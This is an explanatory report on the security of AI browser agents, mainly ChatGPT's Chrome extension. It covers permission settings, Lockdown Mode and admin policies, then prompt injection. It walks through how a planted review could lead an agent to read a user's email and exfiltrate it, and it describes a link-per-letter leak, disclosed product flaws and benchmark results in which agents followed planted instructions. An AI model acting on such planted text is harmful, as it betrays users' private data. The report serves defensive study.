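In June, OpenAI did not put an Elevated Risk label on ordinary site approvals or on the extension as a whole. A user who permanently allowed her webmail host would have given the agent access to years of correspondence without seeing that warning. OpenAI may have decided that its other safeguards were sufficient for a single site. But when it introduced the labels in February, it said it was applying them to "a short list of existing capabilities" (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), so a missing label is weak evidence that a feature is safe.

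The label also affects a customer's contractual protection, because OpenAI offers features that carry it as optional early access, "outside of the standard representations and warranties" for its generally available services. Representations and warranties are statements and promises in a contract, for example that a service will work substantially as described, and the customer may have a claim if one proves false. What a customer gives up depends on the contract, and a company with a negotiated agreement probably has more to lose than a person on a Free plan. A company's lawyers might want to know that an employee can move part of their work outside those promises by changing one setting.

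### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle especially sensitive information. It cuts many of ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services. It launched on 13 February 2026 for Enterprise, Edu, and the healthcare and teacher versions of ChatGPT. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. In December, availability still depended on the account and the rollout, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

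With the mode on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, which may be out of date. OpenAI disables deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits images in its answers. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, can't connect to the network. For personal and self-serve Business accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, the administrator decides which apps stay on.

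OpenAI aims these restrictions at the final stage of data exfiltration. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still reach the model and spoil its answer, but ChatGPT would have fewer ways to follow an instruction to send the user's data to an attacker's website. The mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or the use of conversations for training.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, approved of the approach because the blocks are deterministic and don't depend on an AI model's judgement, which a clever attack might subvert. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to exfiltrate data.

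It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from controlling Chrome tabs, since OpenAI's help page mentions neither Work mode nor the extension. It would be odd for Lockdown Mode to allow tab control, because typing into a live web page can send data out, and the mode restricts other ways of doing that. The mode also turns off Agent mode, which seems similar to tab control.

But "agent mode" refers to an older feature, and OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. The extension began as a Codex tool. Work and Codex also run agents on the same underlying software, according to *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security. Tab control may therefore fall under the Codex exception.

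The second argument seems somewhat stronger because it relies on an exception that OpenAI has put in writing. A user who turns on Lockdown Mode for protection should assume that tab control still works and disable the extension as well. She can also switch the mode off for a single chat from that chat's menu, so the setting under Security doesn't guarantee that every conversation is locked down.

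### Rules for a whole organisation

Enterprise administrators can set limits that members can't relax. They can turn off browser control through the Chrome extension while leaving the built-in browser available, or they can keep the extension and write site rules. Digital Matters reports that Edu administrators have site rules too.

An administrator sets the default for all sites to Allow or Block, then adds exceptions. For example, a charity could block everything except its event calendar and two public grant databases, or allow everything except its donor records and payroll. Each rule applies to an origin, so it can't allow one page of a site and block another. If several rules match, a block takes precedence.

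For each origin, the administrator can separately control access, uploads, downloads and advanced use of CDP. If the charity allows the donor database but blocks downloads from it, ChatGPT can't save the donor list as a file, but it can still read the names on the screen. None of the four controls separates reading from sending, so an administrator who wants ChatGPT to read webmail but never send email would need a connected app with restricted permissions.

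Administrators can also choose how long an ordinary approval lasts and whether members may save lasting ones. Even if a policy allows a site, ChatGPT may still ask each member to approve it. Members can change default settings within the limits set by requirements, so a restriction is binding only if an administrator enters it as a requirement.

The order of policies can also cause trouble. OpenAI processes them from top to bottom, and when a policy set to "Stops after match" matches, it skips every policy below, including the workspace-wide baseline. Suppose the charity blocks its payroll site in the baseline and later writes a looser policy for the fundraising team with that option on. Unless the new policy repeats the payroll rule, the block will no longer apply to the fundraisers. Administrators can preview a policy for a particular user, which should reveal the mistake before they save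 it.

Digital Matters recommends Chrome's own extension policies for organisations outside the Enterprise and Edu plans, because they can block the extension from chosen sites, such as a payment processor. Chrome enforces the block itself, so it should hold regardless of what the user or ChatGPT agrees to.

These policies apply only to browsers or accounts that the organisation manages. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that account policies follow a managed Google account to any device, but don't apply when someone signs in with a personal Gmail account. Policies for an enrolled browser apply on that computer without any sign-in. Neither kind applies to a volunteer who opens the donor database on her own laptop from a personal Chrome profile.

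Even an Enterprise customer may want Chrome's policies as a second layer. OpenAI's rules apply to the ChatGPT workspace, so they presumably don't cover an employee who uses the extension with a personal ChatGPT account. Harmonic Security considers unmanaged and personal accounts the most likely way for an organisation's controls to fail. Chrome's policies apply to the extension itself, whichever ChatGPT account the employee uses.

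### When ChatGPT uses Chrome without the extension

ChatGPT can also operate Chrome through Computer Use. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI says that its browser site policies do not apply in that case. If a company blocked its payroll site for the extension, ChatGPT could still use the site in an ordinary Chrome window.

The gap exists because users approve hosts for the extension but applications for Computer Use, which treats Chrome as a single application. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes an "Always allow" option for each application. Someone who chooses it for Chrome has in effect approved every site that Chrome can open.

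Chrome's extension policies can't close this gap, since no extension is involved. Chrome can block a website completely, but then staff can't open it either. The effective controls are in OpenAI's separate rules for applications, which let an administrator disable Computer Use, block its access to Chrome, or block all applications by default and allow only a few. Blocking only Chrome would leave Edge, Firefox and Safari open. Mac and Windows also need separate rules, because OpenAI identifies applications differently on each.

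Personal users should expect the same problem. If the baker has blocked her bank in the Chrome extension but has also allowed Computer Use to operate Chrome, the blocked list may not protect the bank. Removing the extension wouldn't help either, because Computer Use is a separate plugin. She can remove Chrome from "Always-allowed apps" in the desktop app.

### How Claude in Chrome divides the same decisions

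Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, makes a similar extension for its Claude models. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. With "Manually approve", Claude usually proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the steps it will take. Once the user accepts the plan, Claude works within it and asks before doing anything outside it. With "Automatically approve", Claude checks each of its actions for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user. With "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without asking the user and without the automatic check.

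When a user approves Claude's plan, she agrees to a task as well as a site, whereas a site approval in ChatGPT covers only the site. If Claude plans to find the supplier's latest email in the baker's mailbox and summarise it, it would need new permission to send a reply. However, the user may have to choose the mode that asks her to approve a plan. According to Anthropic's safety guidance, the newer side panel, which runs on Anthropic's Cowork agent, starts in "Automatically approve".

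Anthropic also forbids Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails and files in any mode. Claude therefore couldn't reorder the baker's flour, whereas ChatGPT can once she confirms. Other steps need her explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. This seems to conflict with the description of "Skip all approvals", and Anthropic doesn't explain how both can be true.

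Claude's rules are looser than ChatGPT's on sending webmail. OpenAI names sending a message as a step that needs confirmation. Once a user has permanently allowed Claude to act on a site, Claude still needs approval to download a file, enter potentially sensitive information or grant authorisations, but sending a message isn't on that list. Anthropic does mention "messages sent as you" as one reason to supervise Claude closely in the automatic mode. However, a user who has permanently allowed a webmail site has no written assurance that Claude will ask before sending a routine email.

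Anthropic lets organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans set lists of allowed and blocked sites. It says the same lists apply to the browser built into Claude's desktop app. The extension is on by default on Team plans, so an owner who wants these limits in place from the start has to set them before employees install it.

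## How a web page can give the agent instructions

The AI model behind ChatGPT receives its input as one sequence of tokens. When the baker asks Work what other customers think of her flour supplier, that sequence contains OpenAI's standing instructions, then her request, then the text of the review page. The model generates its next step from the whole sequence.

Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model learns that preference from examples, and the markers don't force it to ignore a command in a web page. If a reviewer writes a sentence on the page that reads like a request from the user, the model may act on it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

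Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Today's language models don't separate the two as strictly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

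A model may follow an attack that it can recognise. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on pages that contained planted instructions. The researchers were from two universities and Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Each model saw each page twice, once to judge whether it contained an attack and once to complete an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack in the separate test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did both on 1.59% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did both on 15.83%. The task prompt told the models not to pause for confirmation, so these rates don't apply to Work.

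The planted text may be invisible to a person. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of the instructions it collected were in parts of a page that the browser doesn't display. But attackers don't have to hide the text. In the collection by Chen and colleagues, the most common places for instructions were ordinary paragraphs and blocks of user-written content, such as comments.

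### Phishing, malicious extensions and jailbreaks

Unlike phishing, prompt injection deceives the model rather than a person, and the user may never see the message. An attacker can also combine the two by planting an instruction that leads ChatGPT to recommend a fake login page.

A malicious browser extension runs its own code, so it doesn't need to get a model to follow instructions. Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) mentions two extensions, with more than 900,000 downloads, that stole browsing data and people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, even an extension without special permissions could read and change prompts in ChatGPT's web page. LayerX, which sells browser security, also calls this prompt injection, but the user can stop it by removing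 the extension, which isn't possible when the instructions are in a stranger's review on a web page.

Users can also try to make a model break its own rules, for instance to get instructions for a weapon. Willison calls this jailbreaking and complains that developers often confuse it with prompt injection, in which the user, like the baker, is the victim and has asked for nothing improper. A company that thinks of both as ways to embarrass a chatbot may not see why prompt injection puts its customers' email at risk.

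### From a planted review to a stolen email

Suppose someone wants to know what the mill charges its customers. He posts a review on the public page, starting with an ordinary complaint about late deliveries. In the rest of the review, he tells AI assistants to find the reader's correspondence with the mill and pass it on. He needs only a site that publishes the review and leaves it up until somebody's agent reads it, so he can do this without knowing the baker.

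The baker asks Work to help her decide whether to renew her contract, taking the reviews into account. The attack can continue only if ChatGPT has permission to use the review site and loads the part of the page with the planted text. If the site has twenty pages of reviews and ChatGPT reads only two, the attack may fail without anyone noticing. The text must also remain after any conversion the software makes before passing the page to the model.

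Next, the model has to treat the review as an instruction. This is the least predictable step, and the attacker is more likely to succeed by asking for something close to the user's own task. Looking through emails from the mill makes sense when the user is deciding whether to renew a contract with it, so that request would stand out less than an instruction to empty her bank account.

ChatGPT then switches to the email tab. The baker must be logged in there and must have approved the webmail host, either for this task only or for later tasks too. If she hasn't approved it, ChatGPT asks her to. But she might expect ChatGPT to need that site, and she has no obvious reason to connect the request with a review.

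Finally, the private text has to reach the attacker. ChatGPT could email it, post it as a reply on the review site, or open a web address that contains it, which the attacker's server would record. OpenAI lists sending a message as a step that requires confirmation, so the attack works only if that check fails or the baker accepts. She has a fair chance of stopping it if ChatGPT shows her a message full of her own prices and a recipient she doesn't know, but less chance if the text is sent in a way that ChatGPT doesn't recognise as sharing.

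OpenAI says in its guide to site tools that instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. That rule is right for this case, but applying it requires some part of the system to identify the instruction as coming from the website, and the attacker has written the instruction to prevent the model from doing so.

The theft fails if any one of these conditions isn't met, but the attacker may still benefit from a partial success. If the model treats the review as true but never opens the email, the baker might read in its reply that the mill is about to close.

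### The lethal trifecta in Chat and Work

Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model still tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

| Condition | Chat mode | Work mode |
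|---|---|---|
| Private data | The open tabs and whatever else is in the conversation | The same, plus what ChatGPT finds by searching and clicking in signed-in sites |
| Untrusted content | Any open page or email that a stranger can write | The same, plus pages that ChatGPT opens during the task |
| A way to send data out | Limited: mainly links, images or web requests, where OpenAI's protections allow them | Messages, forms, public posts and web addresses |

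Work mode therefore meets all three conditions in an ordinary task. The baker can't remove the first condition just by closing her email tab, because ChatGPT can also fill in forms from her chat history and connected plugins, as Gangwar reported. The second condition is hard to remove from any useful browsing task, since even an inbox contains text written by strangers.

Chat mode can't click or type in her tabs, so it lacks the obvious ways to send data out. But a mode that only reads can still leak data if an attacker can influence which pages it fetches. Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” describe a July 2026 case involving Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat, which could open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to follow the links to spell out their user's name and reach the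 user's profile. Each link Claude opened sent one letter to his server. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages.

The same trick may not work in ChatGPT, since OpenAI in February listed protections against data exfiltration through web addresses among its existing safeguards. But the case shows that an agent that can only read pages may still leak data through web addresses.

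The trifecta also describes only data theft. A planted instruction to order forty extra sacks of flour requires just untrusted content and the ability to act. It can succeed without reading private data or sending it anywhere. Only Work can act this way, but in Chat an attacker could still try to change the answer, perhaps to make ChatGPT recommend one mill over another.

### Benchmarks and competitions

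No outside group appears to have published a security test of the ChatGPT extension. The available measurements come from other browser agents, one earlier OpenAI browser, and models in research set-ups.

One of the earlier benchmarks was WASP, from 2025. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that WASP's designers placed handwritten malicious instructions in Reddit comments and in issues on GitLab, a site for software projects. They tested whether an agent that visited these pages during a normal task would do what the attacker wanted. WASP used the same basic attack as the planted review, but it didn't test whether an agent would carry private data from one site to another.

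*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes took part in the research. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a web page. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep its final answer from revealing the attack.

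In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message leads the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The baker could miss her notice period the same way, even if her summary looked normal.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In scenarios where the agent operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the overall rate was 3.13%. These rates count every failed experiment by every participant, so they can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. For example, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, despite its 0.5% rate.

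However, participants in the competition saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger who posts a review doesn't have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The OpenAI models tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, are also several releases old.

Wang and colleagues tested a setup closer to the three-tab case. In each run, an agent first handled private information on one site, such as an email account or a bank, then did an ordinary task on a second, public site where an attacker had planted text asking for that information. The test used ten kinds of private site and five kinds of public site, nearly all of them imitations to avoid risking real people's data. A run counted as a failure only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information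 into the second page.

ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, failed in 99 of 150 runs. It failed most often, in 29 of 30 runs, on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page. It failed in 12 of 30 runs on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post as an ordinary user. When the private site was an email account, it failed in 12 of 15 runs. The researchers saw no copying between separately visited sites when there was no planted text, so the attack seems to have caused the copying.

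This is the most worrying result for the extension, because it concerns another OpenAI product that worked in signed-in sites. But the researchers ran each pairing in Atlas only three times, and the agent had already read the private information as part of its legitimate task, so it didn't have to be led into the email tab first. OpenAI has also retired Atlas. The extension may have better models and stricter checks, but someone would need to repeat the test to find out how much they help.

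Chen and colleagues built 32,187 cases around attack instructions found on web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy but left the instructions unchanged. When replayed, these original instructions succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent.

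The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, other AI models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the instruction. The share of tasks on which an attack eventually worked rose from 0.49% to 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and from 2.05% to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5. For the other five models, it reached between 78.81% and 95.41%. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra in this part of the study.

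The kind of goal made a large difference:

| Model | Attacker wants a changed answer | Attacker wants a changed file, message or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |

The first kind of goal resembles what an attacker could achieve in Chat, and the second needs something like Work. Corrupting what an agent tells its user appears easier than making it act, at least for these two models. That is mildly reassuring about Work, but a success rate above a quarter is still high for an attack that changes something. It is less reassuring about Chat, where the user isn't asked to confirm anything before getting a false answer.

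### Flaws that researchers found in released products

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that they could take over Perplexity's Comet browser with a Reddit comment. Chaikin and Sahib published the finding in *Agentic Browser Security*. In the demonstration, a user asks Comet to summarise a page containing the planted comment. According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, the comment leads the agent to fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post it in a reply, where the attacker can read it. The attack involves all three parts of the trifecta, although the user asked only for a summary.

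According to Brave, Comet passed page text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*). Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity issued an incomplete fix two days later, according to a timeline by ToolsLib. On 13 August, Brave thought a further patch had worked, but it later found that the patch hadn't fully solved the problem. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the vulnerability, in a statement quoted by PPC Land. In October, Brave showed that attackers could also place instructions in screenshots, but Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether the browser makers had fixed the flaws it described.

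In October 2025, the security company NeuralTrust described an attack through the address bar of ChatGPT Atlas, where users could enter both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. An attacker could write text that looked like a link but wasn't a valid address, and if a user pasted it in, Atlas would treat it as the user's request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, lists the disclosure. The attack matters less now that OpenAI has retired Atlas. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account from the Brave side, OpenAI paid attention to the work on Comet and adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

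Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude is more similar to ChatGPT's. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Koi Security had found a flaw in it, called ShadowPrompt. The extension accepted prompts from any web address ending in claude.ai, and one such address hosted a component with a security hole. A hostile website could use the hole to send Claude a prompt "as if the user wrote" it. The user only had to visit the site. BeyondMachines reports that Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41, released on 15 January, by making the extension accept messages only from the main claude.ai domain.

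Better training could not have prevented ShadowPrompt. The attacker's instructions arrived through the channel reserved for the user, so even a model that ignored every instruction in a web page would have followed them. But the flaw was an ordinary software bug, so Anthropic could fix it by changing the code.

LayerX then found that another installed extension could control Claude's extension. LayerX says it used the flaw to summarise a user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message. It reported the flaw on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic issued a fix on 6 May that added approval steps for privileged actions. LayerX told CyberScoop that it could still take over the agent in some scenarios and that the fix was partial. This attack needs a malicious extension on the victim's computer, so it is harder to use than a planted comment.

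As of early December 2026, no outside researcher appears to have publicly reported a comparable flaw in the ChatGPT extension. That isn't strong evidence that it has none, because the current version is seven weeks old and the companies that found flaws in Comet and Claude often waited weeks or months to publish.

### Attacks on ordinary users

There also appears to be no confirmed public case in which a hidden instruction in a web page caused a browser agent to steal from an ordinary user or expose their data. The demonstrations above used the researchers' own accounts. In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, though he expected something expensive to happen eventually.

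Hostile text has certainly reached real agents, because Chen and colleagues collected examples from pages that people's agents had opened. Of their cases, which include a smaller set from an earlier benchmark, 6,887 were meant to exfiltrate data. The collection can't establish whether any of those agents followed the instructions and a user lost something as a result.

Victims might not find out about an attack. A website's records would show an action from the user's own session, and the agent's answer might look normal. A baker who asked for a summary of her reviews and got a good one would have little reason to check her sent mail. In one part of the study by Chen and colleagues, attackers made an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite change something on 194 tasks, even though a detector screened pages for it. On 182 of those tasks, the agent also finished the user's job.

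The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a crime that victims usually notice, such as burglary. It is still some evidence, because if thefts of this kind were common, some victims would probably have traced their losses to an agent by now, as they have with malicious extensions.

### How a one-per-cent risk adds up

Even if each attack has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows as the agent meets more hostile pages. If each encounter has the same chance *p* of success, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

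| Success rate per hostile page | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Willison says that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

However, an agent would probably take a long time to meet a hundred hostile pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened a hundred randomly chosen pages a day would meet about 0.3 such pages a year on average. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be about one in 340.

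Most of those "successes" would also be harmless. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions, often to confuse or turn away AI crawlers, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Comments and other user contributions, the route in the baker's case, accounted for only 220 instructions on 127 pages.

But people send agents to reviews, forums and inboxes, where strangers can write, rather than to random pages, and a public crawl doesn't include inboxes. An attacker can also email the baker instead of waiting. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed an instruction worded like an ordinary remark. The risk could be far lower than one in 340 for someone who uses Work on a few familiar sites, and far higher if an attacker has singled that person out.

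The 1% isn't fixed either. An attacker can buy a ChatGPT subscription, test different wordings on his own account, and post only the one that works. The rise from 0.49% to 65.23% for GPT-5.5 gives some idea of how much this testing can help, although a real attacker has to guess what his victim will ask.

The encounters are not independent either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had once succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks in their rerun set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. An average success rate of 1% could therefore mean that one text in a hundred works nearly every time and the rest never work. If the one that works is in a review of a popular flour mill, every customer who uses the same model to read it faces much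 the same risk until the site removes the review or OpenAI finds a way to block it.

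## Defences against hidden instructions and their limits

OpenAI can train the model to ignore the instructions planted in the review, or run a filter that catches them before the model acts. Engineers call these defences probabilistic because they make a theft less likely but don't rule it out. OpenAI could also build the browser tool so that ChatGPT cannot open the baker's email during a task about flour reviews. This limit is structural, and it holds even if the model follows the planted instructions.

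### Training and automated attackers

A developer needs many examples of planted text to teach a model to resist it. During training, Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. The company also keeps a growing library of attacks, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. These attacks come from its own automated attackers, monitoring of real use, and outside red-teamers, who attack a system with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models.

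Developers also want to find attacks before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to write injections against Atlas, its now retired browser. The attacking model sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered that text during a task. The simulator returns the agent's actions and reasoning, and the attacking model then revises the injection. It can repeat this several times before producing a final version. Outside attackers have less information because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

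In OpenAI's demonstration, an attacker sends the user a malicious email. The user later asks Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent reads the malicious email and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI published no success rates with this account, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. Wang and colleagues later found a high failure rate in Atlas, which suggests that the update left much of the problem unsolved.

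Automated attackers have improved quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI later got the opposite result with GPT-Red, its newer automated attacker. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a private copy of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This gives OpenAI more attacks to train on, but it also means that a model can do well against human attackers and still be vulnerable in most scenarios to a better attacker.

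### Filters on pages and actions

A filter is usually a separate model that performs one task. Anthropic uses two kinds in Claude in Chrome. Its "probes" scan whatever Claude receives from a page or an email. If a probe detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Another classifier examines each action Claude is about to take, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, and blocks any that doesn't match the user's request.

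In the baker's case, a probe might catch the part of the review addressed to AI assistants, and the action classifier might catch an email that sends her prices to a stranger. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. The layers are probably less independent than that, because an attacker who words his request to fit the baker's own task is more likely to get past both. He would still have to get her correspondence out, which is harder to pass off as part of that task.

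### OpenAI's results for the GPT-6 models

Developers publish most of their attack rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra and, in an appendix, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative. The card includes two measurements of Astra's resistance to prompt injection, but neither tests the Chrome extension.

OpenAI ran one of the tests itself, using attacks from GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that got through fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been. OpenAI doesn't state how many attacks it used.

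Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, ran the other test. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. Nobody adapted the attacks to Astra during the test, and safeguards were on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

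Astra therefore improved about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The gap partly reflects different measures, since one test counts single attacks and the other counts sets of 15. Training plausibly contributes too, because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra had already been trained on the kind of attack used in OpenAI's test. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

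OpenAI reports "substantial improvements" for GPT-6 Sol over its predecessor but gives the rates only in a chart. For another test in the same card, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task in an environment with no internet connection, where it could find a message board apparently used by other AI agents. Posts on the board urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none.

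OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The difference between Sol and Astra still matters to extension users, because the permission settings are the same whichever model operates the browser. The September results may not hold for newer Work models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Anthropic's results for browser use

Anthropic has published more about browser attacks than OpenAI has. For the 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The table lists its later results.

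| Model and date of publication | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Yes, by Anthropic's description | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Yes, by Anthropic's description | 3.70% | 0% |
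| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No; the attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The figures come from Anthropic's November post and its system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each test used different attacks, so the column without safeguards doesn't show a trend, and Opus 4.8's higher rate doesn't by itself mean it is worse than Opus 4.5. The safeguards in the 2026 tests were the probes and the action classifier together. Anthropic ran the models for those tests in Cowork, the agent behind the newer side panel in its Chrome extension.

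Anthropic has since retested Opus 4.5 on stronger attacks by professional red-teamers. These attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The same safeguards had cut the success rate of the older attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. The two tests differed in some settings, but an attack success rate clearly can go out of date within a year even when the product hasn't changed.

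If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, that is roughly 0.3%. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and if each scenario counts once, the limit is closer to 3%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

Fable 5.1's results also show that one safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier suspects that a request involves dangerous cyber or biological work, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, which is easier to fool. Older models handled about 16% of the browser attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without injection safeguards. Attack text can resemble hacking material, so an attack may itself trigger the switch.

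Anthropic also reports results on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, which allow a rough comparison with OpenAI. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks for Fable, nearly the same number as for Astra, and tested Fable without Anthropic's added filters against prompt injection. Fable's rate rose to 4.1% when it had to operate a screen, which is closest to what Work does in Chrome. On this evidence, Claude resists planted instructions better than ChatGPT does, although Gray Swan tested neither company's extension.

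### Google's limits on sites and actions

Designers of structural defences assume that an attack will sometimes fool the model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several such defences that Google built into Chrome's Gemini agent, alongside training and a classifier that checks every page.

One defence limits which sites the agent can combine in a task. A separate component selects the origins relevant to the user's request. Some are read-only, and on the others the agent can also click and type. Chrome doesn't pass the model content from any other origin, including adverts embedded in an approved page. The agent can propose adding a site during the task, but the component, which sees no web content, must approve it first, so instructions planted in a review can't directly influence the decision.

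If the baker asks only for a summary of the reviews, Chrome could make the review site read-only and keep ChatGPT out of her email. The review's author would then have nothing to steal and no way to get data out. The protection weakens if she also wants ChatGPT to search her correspondence with the mill, because searching requires typing into the webmail site, and an agent that can type and click there can also send a message.

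Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google had begun with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent can both read and act. It wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before it tightened them.

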